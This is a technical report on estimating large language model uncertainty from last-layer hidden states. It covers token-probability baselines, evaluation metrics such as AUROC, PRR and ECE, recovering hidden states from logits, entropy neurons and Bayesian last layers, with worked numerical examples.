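# Estimating language model uncertainty from last-layer representations

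## What is a last-layer representation, and how is an uncertainty score judged?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each new token, it computes a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, called the last-layer hidden state, and converts that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Uncertainty estimation gives the model's output a score that should be high when the output is likely to be wrong, so that a system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. The obvious source for this score is the token probabilities, but some researchers use the hidden state instead. Some methods put a probability distribution over the weights that act on the vector (a Bayesian last layer), some measure how far the vector lies from those of familiar text, and some train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify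 vectors that accompany false answers.

All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. The findings may not carry over to much larger closed models.

### From a token to a probability

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and follow its final token through a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models. The model looks up the token's row in an embedding matrix, which gives a starting vector $h_0$ of $d$ numbers. A stack of blocks then modifies the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation, each block makes two additions to this running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream.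 An attention sublayer adds a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at this position and earlier ones. A feed-forward sublayer then adds a nonlinear function of the position's own vector. After block $\ell$ the running vector is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

A user in the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2* extracts 33 sets of vectors from a Llama 2 model, one from the embedding and one from each of the 32 blocks. Each set contains a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token.

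Two steps remain after the last block, $L$. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives them in one line:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a variant that needs less computation because it skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit, an unnormalised score, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. Some models reuse the transposed embedding matrix as $W_U$ instead of learning a separate one (*Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, 2022).

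Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model computes these probabilities from the single normalised vector, which may contain information that is missing from the probabilities.

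### What "last layer" refers to

Researchers use the phrase "last-layer hidden state" loosely. It can mean the vector before or after the final normalisation. The difference matters because normalisation removes the overall scale of $h_L$, so only a distance computed before it can reflect that scale. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for the most widely used open-source model library, warns that the final entry in a model's list of hidden states does not always match the output named "last hidden state", since some models normalise or otherwise process the vector before returning it. Two teams can therefore report last-layer results on the same model but have analysed different vectors. In this report, "last-layer hidden state" means the vector after the final normalisation unless the text says otherwise.

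Other authors use the output of the second-to-last block because they think the last one is too specialised in choosing the next token. In a model fine-tuned as a classifier, a small matrix with one row per label replaces the unembedding matrix, and "last layer" often means those weights rather than the vector they multiply. The term usually refers to the weights in Bayesian work and to the vector in distance-based work.

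A whole answer raises a further problem, since twenty tokens leave twenty vectors. There are three common ways of getting down to one:

- Take the vector at the last generated token, which attention has allowed to draw on everything before it.
- Average the vectors over all generated tokens. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, do this for their distance scores.
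- Take the vector at the last prompt token, the one that yields the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

The last of these is computed before the model writes anything, so it is the same vector whichever answer the model then samples. A score computed from it alone can only flag the question as risky, because it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish query-level scores, which depend on the prompt, from scores for a particular prompt and answer together. The choice of position also affects how well detection works.

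Descriptions of a method do not always specify which layer it reads. INSIDE, for example, samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread. Kang and colleagues describe it as reading the last token at a middle layer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines the same score on the "decoder hidden state" of the last generated token but does not name a layer.

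### Two kinds of uncertainty, three tasks

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. "Who won the final?" has many correct answers if nobody says which final, and no amount of training data would settle which one is meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English and then used in a language with little available text, where more multilingual data would help.

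The standard way to separate the two supposes that the training data $\mathcal{D}$ leave several settings of the weights $w$ plausible, and averages over them:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H[p(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $I$ is mutual information, which here measures how much predictions differ across the plausible weight settings. Suppose there are two equally plausible settings and two possible answers. If both settings give 50:50, the total entropy is 0.69 (in natural-log units) and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 99:1 and the other 1:99, the average is still 50:50 and the total is still 0.69, but only about 0.06 is aleatoric and about 0.64 is epistemic. A single trained network gives only one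 distribution, so a 50:50 output could come from either case. This is the main argument for placing a distribution over at least some of the weights.

"Uncertainty estimation" can also refer to three different goals: detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to fit the model or detector; predicting which answers are wrong; and giving calibrated probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. A method that achieves one goal may not achieve the others. For example, detecting OOD inputs may not predict errors, because a model may translate an unusual legal text correctly but repeat a popular misconception when asked an ordinary question.

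*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on features or logits test whether an input produces an atypical representation or an unconfident prediction, not whether it came from a different distribution. The features a model learned for its task may not separate the two distributions, and the best distance measure depends on the unfamiliar data, which isn't available in advance. Agnimo and colleagues likewise interpret distance scores as measures of familiarity, not of confidence in a response.

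The definition of a wrong response also varies. In RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses written from supplied documents, human annotators marked every passage that the documents contradict or do not support. Agnimo and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it has one such passage, even if the passage is true. For closed-book question answering, they use a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. Kang and colleagues hold that any evaluation against correctness inherently targets epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. That seems right when each question has one clear answer, but when a question is ambiguous, a model can miss the reference answer without lacking any knowledge.

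### Confidence from the token probabilities

The baseline for any score taken from hidden states is what the token probabilities already provide with almost no extra computation. For a single token, the simplest measures are the top probability and the entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. In the Canberra example, the top probability is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. Distributions with the same top probability can have very different entropies. If the top token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.69, but if the rest is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the entropy is 4.1.

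For an answer of $T$ tokens, maximum sequence probability (MSP) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced:

$$\text{MSP} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Vashurin and colleagues report one minus this product as the uncertainty, Agnimo and colleagues its negative logarithm. Both versions put answers in the same order. Perplexity averages over tokens before exponentiating,

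$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

and mean token entropy averages the entropy at each position.

MSP penalises longer answers because each extra token multiplies the product by a probability below one. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" as one token with probability 0.80, and another time gives the same answer in a six-token sentence where each token has probability 0.95. MSP is 0.80 for the single word and $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$ for the sentence, so the sentence looks less certain even though each of its tokens had a higher probability. Perplexity, for which lower means more confident, reverses the order, with 1.25 for the word and 1.05 for the sentence.

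Averaging can hide a doubtful token among routine ones. Suppose a twenty-token answer has nineteen tokens with probability 0.99 and one, a date, with probability 0.40. Its perplexity is 1.06, close to that of the six-token sentence, while its MSP falls to 0.33. Penalizing length can also be appropriate, since a longer response has more places to go wrong. Among the RAGTruth responses of Llama-2-13B, Agnimo and colleagues found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest.

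### Ranking and calibration

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 has a higher score than all three right ones, and the one at 0.4 has a higher score than two of them. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

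AUROC requires a yes-or-no verdict on every answer. For translations or summaries, whose quality comes in degrees, someone has to choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that arbitrary cut-offs have made results from different papers hard to compare. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which works with graded quality. It tracks the average quality of the answers that remain as the most uncertain ones are rejected first, and compares the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer:

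$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Using the score to reject zero, one, two, three and then four of the same five answers gives accuracies of 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 on those that remain. The oracle would get 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random rejection would stay at 0.60 on average. Summed over the five steps, the score gains 1.02 over random rejection and the oracle gains 1.35, so PRR is 1.02/1.35, or about 0.75. A PRR of zero means the score is no better than random rejection, and a negative PRR means it is worse. PRR is often lower than AUROC for the same result. For example, on the trivia dataset TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, Kang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 and a PRR of 0.65 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

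A baseline's PRR also depends on answer length. Vashurin and colleagues pooled seven tasks and two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and measured a PRR of 0.71 for both MSP and perplexity on outputs of one or two symbols. On outputs of 86 to 138 symbols, PRR fell to 0.54 for MSP and 0.41 for perplexity, and above 210 symbols it was 0.26 for both. Perplexity removes MSP's length penalty, but this did not improve PRR on long answers.

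Response length can also inflate a score's AUROC. On the Llama-2-13B responses in RAGTruth, token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty estimators that Agnimo and colleagues tried. Among responses of similar length, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A hidden-state score could therefore get a fairly high AUROC just by tracking length, so a token-count baseline is useful in any comparison.

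AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and PRR only on that order and the quality of the answers, so neither reveals whether a stated confidence of 0.9 means anything. Expected calibration error (ECE) does. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

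Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the true outcome, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The table uses the same five answers as before. Confidence is one minus uncertainty, interpreted as the probability that the answer is right. The second row compresses the confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1 without changing their order. The third row gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, the overall accuracy. ECE uses a single bin because there are so few answers.

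| Confidence in the two wrong answers | Confidence in the three right answers | AUROC | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 0.91, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Squeezing the scores preserves their ranking but makes them badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.60. The constant score has a perfect ECE but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. NLL is sensitive to both faults, so it is useful alongside ECE, but it is harder to interpret because either fault could produce a poor value.

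Ranking and calibration are also separate in practice. Vashurin and colleagues fitted an order-preserving curve from raw uncertainty to expected answer quality on held-out data. PRR stayed about the same, while for almost all methods the squared error between confidence and quality was clearly lower than with simple rescaling. Poor calibration can therefore often be fixed afterwards with labelled examples from the right task, but no order-preserving adjustment can fix a poor ranking. Kang and colleagues also use "calibration" for any mapping of raw scores into the range from 0 to 1, including min-max scaling, but scores rescaled that way may not behave like probabilities.

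## Does the last hidden state hold anything the logits do not?

The last hidden state usually holds almost nothing that the full set of next-token probabilities does not, because anyone who has the unembedding matrix can generally calculate the hidden state from those probabilities. A confidence score such as the top probability does lose information, because it reduces tens of thousands of probabilities to one number.

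### From the probabilities back to the hidden state

The logits are $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the last-layer hidden state, with $d$ entries, and $W$ is the unembedding matrix, with $V$ rows. In Llama-3.1-8B, $V$ is 128,256 and $d$ is 4,096, so the logits give about 31 equations for each unknown entry of $h$.

Softmax loses only one thing. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits up to a shared constant. Subtracting the average log-probability removes that constant:

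$$c_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log p_j = z_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j.$$

In matrix form, $c = W_c h$, where $W_c$ is $W$ with each column's mean subtracted. If $W_c$ has full column rank, so that every nonzero change to $h$ changes $c$, least squares gives $h$ exactly:

$$h = (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top c.$$

The rank condition has to apply to $W_c$, because $W$ can have full column rank even when softmax removes a direction of $h$. If the rows of $W$ are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the second entry of $h$ adds the same amount to all three logits, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

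Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this inverse of softmax to study closed models. Since $d$ numbers determine every output, a model's centred log-probabilities all lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. They counted the dimensions in outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that its hidden states had about 4,096 entries. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that even without $W$, the log-probabilities of slightly more than $d$ tokens give $h$ up to an unknown linear map. They used $d + 100$ random tokens because some tokens have nearly dependent rows, so choosing exactly $d$ could lose information.

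In a model with three tokens and two hidden dimensions, the full set of probabilities can determine the hidden state, while a summary of them may not. If the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the logits are $h_1$, $h_2$ and 0, so $h_1 = \log(p_1/p_3)$ and $h_2 = \log(p_2/p_3)$.

| Probabilities | Hidden state | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | (1.10, 0) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
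| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | (4.09, 3.66) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | (0, 1.10) | 0.60 | 0.95 |

All three hidden states give the same top probability. Entropy distinguishes the second from the other two, but it is the same for the first and third, even though their most likely tokens differ.

### Where a better score could come from

If a score computed from $h$ predicts errors better than logit confidence does, one possible reason is that the score uses more than one number. Suppose a model is usually right when it prefers the first token in the example and often wrong when it prefers the second. A probe can learn this difference from $h$, but the top probability and the entropy are the same in both cases.

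The probe may also use a position that the baseline makes little use of. The hidden state at the last token of an answer gives the probabilities for the next token, and MSP uses at most one of them, the probability of stopping.

The probe's gain over MSP could also come from its training data. MSP needs no labelled answers, whereas a probe may train on thousands of answers marked right or wrong and learn which topics the model handles badly. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the log-probabilities with the same labels. If the probe is linear, this classifier can match it exactly, because the equation for $h$ turns any weighted sum of the entries of $h$ into a weighted sum of the entries of $c$.

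The two probes are equivalent in principle but not equally easy to train. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on log-probabilities has 128,256 inputs instead of 4,096, so it may fit worse with few labels. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a restricted class of predictors can extract. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Computation such as decryption can therefore increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about learned features, which are easier to learn from than raw counts of word sequences.

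Nazir and colleagues provide a rough test of how much the form matters. They trained models to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities at a single generation step. With Llama 2 Chat, a model given the raw log-probabilities reconstructed 17.0% of prompts exactly, and one given a compressed vector that is linear in $h$ reconstructed 24.3%. With base Llama 2, the figures were 26.6% and 27.0%. The two inputs were theoretically equivalent, so the more convenient form may have helped with Llama 2 Chat, but it made almost no difference with the base model.

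### Scale, weak directions and missing probabilities

Calculating the hidden state from the logits gives the vector after the final normalisation, so it cannot restore the vector's original scale or, with LayerNorm, the mean of its entries. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how normalisation puts every vector on the surface of a sphere, which the linear layer then stretches and rotates into an ellipse.

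Even after normalisation, some directions of $h$ are harder to recover than others. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the centred matrix as

$$W_c = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of the hidden state. Moving $h$ by one unit along $v_i$ moves the centred logits by a distance $\sigma_i$, the singular value. Recovering that component means dividing by $\sigma_i$, which also magnifies rounding errors. With a singular value of 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the logits becomes an error of 10 in the hidden state. If the singular value is zero, the component is lost.

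Few directions seem to be that weak. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) examined ten base models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, after merging the final normalisation's learned scale into $W$. In the weakest 5% of directions, the average squared singular value was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions. Only the two Qwen3 models had singular values near zero, in two of 4,096 directions for the 8B model and three of 2,048 for the 1.7B model. Normalisation limits how much information is lost in these directions. It fixes the vector's length before the learned scale is applied, so the components that affect the logits determine the combined size of the hidden ones, but not their signs or how that size is divided among them.

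Xu also found that weak directions affect the prediction more than their singular values suggest. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely next words and nothing else is plausible, raising one logit slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction. Doing the same to two very unlikely tokens moves the logits just as far but barely affects any probability. A singular value gives every token's logit equal weight, so it can be small for a direction that separates the leading candidates.

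To test this, Xu replaced each document's component in the weakest 5% of directions with its average and compared the result with random changes of the same length. Across 1,024 web documents, the logits moved less than under random changes in every model, but the predicted distribution and the loss changed several times more on average. However, the predicted distribution changed more than under random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these directions store information the unembedding discards. The hallucination detector that Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) propose in *HARP* draws on that idea.

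Missing probabilities are a bigger obstacle for users of closed models, whose application programming interfaces (APIs) typically return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues showed how to recover the full probability vector from APIs that let users add a bias to chosen logits. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with five probabilities returned per call, they estimated that one full vector would take 25,000 calls. After collecting enough full vectors to map the model's $d$-dimensional subspace, they could obtain each further one in about 800 calls, because $d$ probabilities determine the rest. This is feasible for studying a model, but 800 calls per token is hardly practical for scoring every token of every answer.

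### Neurons that lower confidence through weak directions

Some models appear to use very weak directions to adjust their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A few, known as entropy neurons, have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to near zero after about the 755th, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into the directions with these near-zero values.

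They act through the final normalisation. They add a large component in a direction that barely affects the logits, which makes the whole vector longer. Normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks the components that do affect the logits. In the earlier example, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If an entropy neuron doubles the vector's length, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.67 to 0.51 and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02, but the order of the three cities stays the same.

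Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting a neuron's activation to its average and measuring the change in loss. They then repeated the test with the divisor in the final LayerNorm held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the change in loss for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

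Later work supports the mechanism but leaves unclear how much it affects the model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work with a constant in place of LayerNorm's divisor. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. According to the paper, the loss of these neurons may not explain all of the overconfidence, since removing normalisation also disturbs the rest of the network.

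*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions given further training, such as instruction tuning. The two kinds differ in confidence but have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons do not seem to explain the difference. Entropy neurons also influence more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing them made models more likely to copy an answer from the prompt instead of giving one from memory. The effect was small, with transition scores of 2% to 6.2% across four models, but it was larger than for almost all random sets of neurons.

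These neurons act by changing the probabilities, so logit confidence already includes their effect. But it cannot show whether an entropy of 1.02 comes from close competition between candidates or from a clear preference that the neurons have flattened. The hidden state could help distinguish the two, because more of its length lies in the weak directions in the second case.

### What a few logits retain

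A practical score may use a few dozen logits, more than a single number but far fewer than the full vector. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured what information remains when different numbers of logits are kept. They showed images to three open vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. One set of images showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. Some versions had added noise or blur, which often changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

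The researchers then trained linear probes to predict facts about the image from the hidden state or from the highest logits for the first answer token. Some facts affected the answer, such as the amount of noise, while others were mostly irrelevant to it, such as the number of other objects in the scene. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Lower is better for the two error columns.

| Input to the probe | Error on noise level | Accuracy on target's colour | Error on number of other objects |
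|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| About 33 to 41 logits | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A few dozen of the more than 150,000 logits predicted the target's colour almost as well as the hidden state did. The logits also predicted colour when the question had not mentioned it, though less well. Predicting information about other objects took many more logits, and the results were still worse than with the hidden state.

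The top two logits predict noise only modestly better than the baseline, with an error of 0.78 against 1.00, though Fedzechkina and colleagues write that they predict it accurately. A yes-or-no confidence score uses roughly these two logits. Including variants such as "Yes" and "NO", around a dozen tokens in all, reduced the error to 0.10, so much of the information about image quality was in the output but not in the top two logits.

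The team also simulated an API that returns only the 20 highest logits for each answer, setting every other logit to the smallest of those 20. Even when the probe covered 500 to 600 tokens, its accuracy on colour was only 0.48, and its error on the number of other objects was 1.55. The lower logits that such an API omits are evidently informative too.

These results are about what images contain, not whether answers are right. They also compare logits with the best layer for each fact, usually an intermediate one. The last layer typically did almost as well, so the choice of layer probably accounts for only part of the remaining gap. By the algebra above, a probe on all the logits could match one on the last-layer hidden state, apart from rounding and any directions with zero singular values.

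### Can the last state hold more than an earlier one?

The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about something else. Let $Y$ be whether an answer is wrong, $s$ a confidence score computed from the probabilities $p$, and $H_\ell$ the set of hidden states after block $\ell$ at this position and all earlier ones. Each item is a function of the one to its right in

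$$I(Y; s) \le I(Y; p) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; H_\ell),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The last state therefore cannot hold more about $Y$ than all the earlier states together.

The last hidden state can hold more information than a single earlier state at the same position, because attention brings in information from other positions. Suppose a prompt contains two random digits, each 0 or 1, and the model's answer is wrong exactly when they differ. Before any attention, the state at the second digit depends only on that digit and its position, so it gives no information about whether the answer is wrong. After attention brings in the first digit, a state at the same position can show whether the answer is wrong. The two initial states together already contained this information, so the data processing inequality still holds, but it doesn't determine whether a middle-layer state or the last-layer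 state at one position holds more.

In exact arithmetic, even a single state from an early layer tends to hold the same information about the prompt as a single state from a later one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in a standard decoder-only transformer with smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last token. The same reasoning applies to a model cut off after an intermediate block. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Deliberate choices such as quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, can break the guarantee.

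In principle, a middle-layer state and the last-layer state at the final token both identify the whole prompt, and usually the full probabilities do too. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one prompt fits a given hidden state, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. A small probe trained on a few thousand labelled answers cannot reconstruct the prompt and check the facts. It depends on usable information, meaning what it can extract from the state. The data-processing inequality does not apply to usable information, so a later layer can make errors easier or harder to detect.

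Weak unembedding directions provide an example of a signal that fades. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) shuffled the components in the weakest 5% of these directions between positions at layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B. When the model read passages that contradicted well-known facts, the shuffling reduced how often it preferred the passage's answer from 0.88 to 0.22 on one dataset. Accuracy on questions about cities asked without a passage only fell from 1.00 to 0.99. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the preference for the passage's answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65 on the same contradictory passages.

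The proportion of a state's length in these directions also helped detect answers that human annotators had marked as unsupported by the supplied text. For Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the same measurement in directions of medium strength. Performance generally improved with depth but dropped near the final layer, and Kuleshova and colleagues recommend measuring the signal about 80% of the way through the network.

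## How does a Bayesian last layer turn a hidden state into an uncertainty estimate?

A Bayesian last layer estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions for a new input vary across plausible values of the output weights. The rest of the network has fixed weights, so one pass through the language model gives the hidden state $h$, and estimating the uncertainty then takes only a small calculation on that vector.

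### Bayesian linear regression

The simplest version predicts a number, such as a rating, as $y = w^\top h$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Before training, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\lambda$, where precision is one divided by variance. After training on hidden states $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior over the weights with covariance and mean

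$$S = \Big(\lambda I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \hat w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,S\sum_i h_i y_i.$$

The prediction for a new hidden state $h$ has mean $\hat w^\top h$ and variance $h^\top S h + \sigma^2$. The first term of the variance, $h^\top S h$, is epistemic because more data would shrink it, and the noise term $\sigma^2$ is aleatoric.

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, the prior precision and the noise variance are both 1, and the training set has ten examples at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). The matrix to invert is diagonal with entries 11 and 2, so its inverse $S$ is diagonal with entries 1/11 and 1/2.

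| New hidden state | $h^\top S h$ before training | $h^\top S h$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 4.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |

The variance is low in directions with many training examples and grows with the square of the hidden state's length, much like a Mahalanobis distance. In a transformer, the final normalisation keeps the length within a fairly narrow range, so direction matters more.

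The last row shows a weakness. No training example lies near (−1, 0), but the variance there is only 0.09, because a linear model uses the same first weight in both directions, and that weight is already well estimated. The labels also have no effect on $S$. If half the examples at (1, 0) had the label 5 and half had −5, the epistemic variance would still be 0.09, and the disagreement would count as noise.

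### The Laplace approximation for classifiers

With a softmax or sigmoid output, the posterior no longer has an exact formula. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to it. For a classifier with two classes, the steps are:

1. Train the model as usual with weight decay, which acts as a Gaussian prior. The trained weights $\hat w$ are then at a peak of the posterior.
2. Measure how sharply the loss curves around $\hat w$. For the last layer, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is $H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$.
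3. Invert it to get $S = H^{-1}$. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian with this covariance.
4. For a new input, compute the mean logit $m = \hat w^\top h$ and its variance $v = h^\top S h$.
5. Average the sigmoid over that Gaussian to get a probability.

Steps 2 and 3 come after training, so the method works on a model that someone else has trained, as long as the training data are available.

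The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the main difference from regression. It is 0.25 for an example predicted at 0.5 and about 0.01 for one predicted at 0.99. With a prior precision of 1, ten examples at (1, 0) reduce the variance there from 1 to 0.29 if the model predicts them at 0.5, but only to 0.91 if it predicts them at 0.99. A model fine-tuned on a small dataset often fits it almost perfectly, so the variance can depend heavily on the prior precision, which practitioners usually tune.

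The average in step 5 has no exact formula either. The usual shortcut, the probit correction, replaces the sigmoid with a Gaussian cumulative distribution of nearly the same shape, which gives

$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With a mean logit of 2 and a variance of 4.5, the divisor is 1.66, the corrected logit is 1.20, and confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.77. With a variance of 0.09, confidence stays at 0.88. The spread of logits also makes it possible to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. At a variance of 4.5, the total entropy is about 0.54, of which 0.35 is aleatoric and 0.19 is epistemic. At 0.09, the epistemic part is below 0.01.

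The correction also limits confidence on extreme inputs. If the logit of 2 at (0, 3) comes from a weight of 2/3, the logit at (0, 30) is 20, and an ordinary classifier's confidence is practically 1. The variance there is 450, so the corrected confidence is 0.82, and it goes no higher however far the input moves in that direction. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) cite evidence that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer measurably reduces overconfidence in networks with ReLU activations. They also point out that the Gaussian covers only one solution, and that the method ignores uncertainty in the features, a simplification that *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) examines.

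### Why confidence falls but the answer stays the same

With two classes, the probit correction divides the logit by a positive number, which can't change its sign or the predicted class. With more classes, each logit has its own variance. If the variances are equal, every logit shrinks by the same factor, as when entropy neurons lengthen the hidden state before normalisation. In the earlier example, a variance of 4.5 on all three logits lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.67 to 0.54 and leaves the three cities in the same order.

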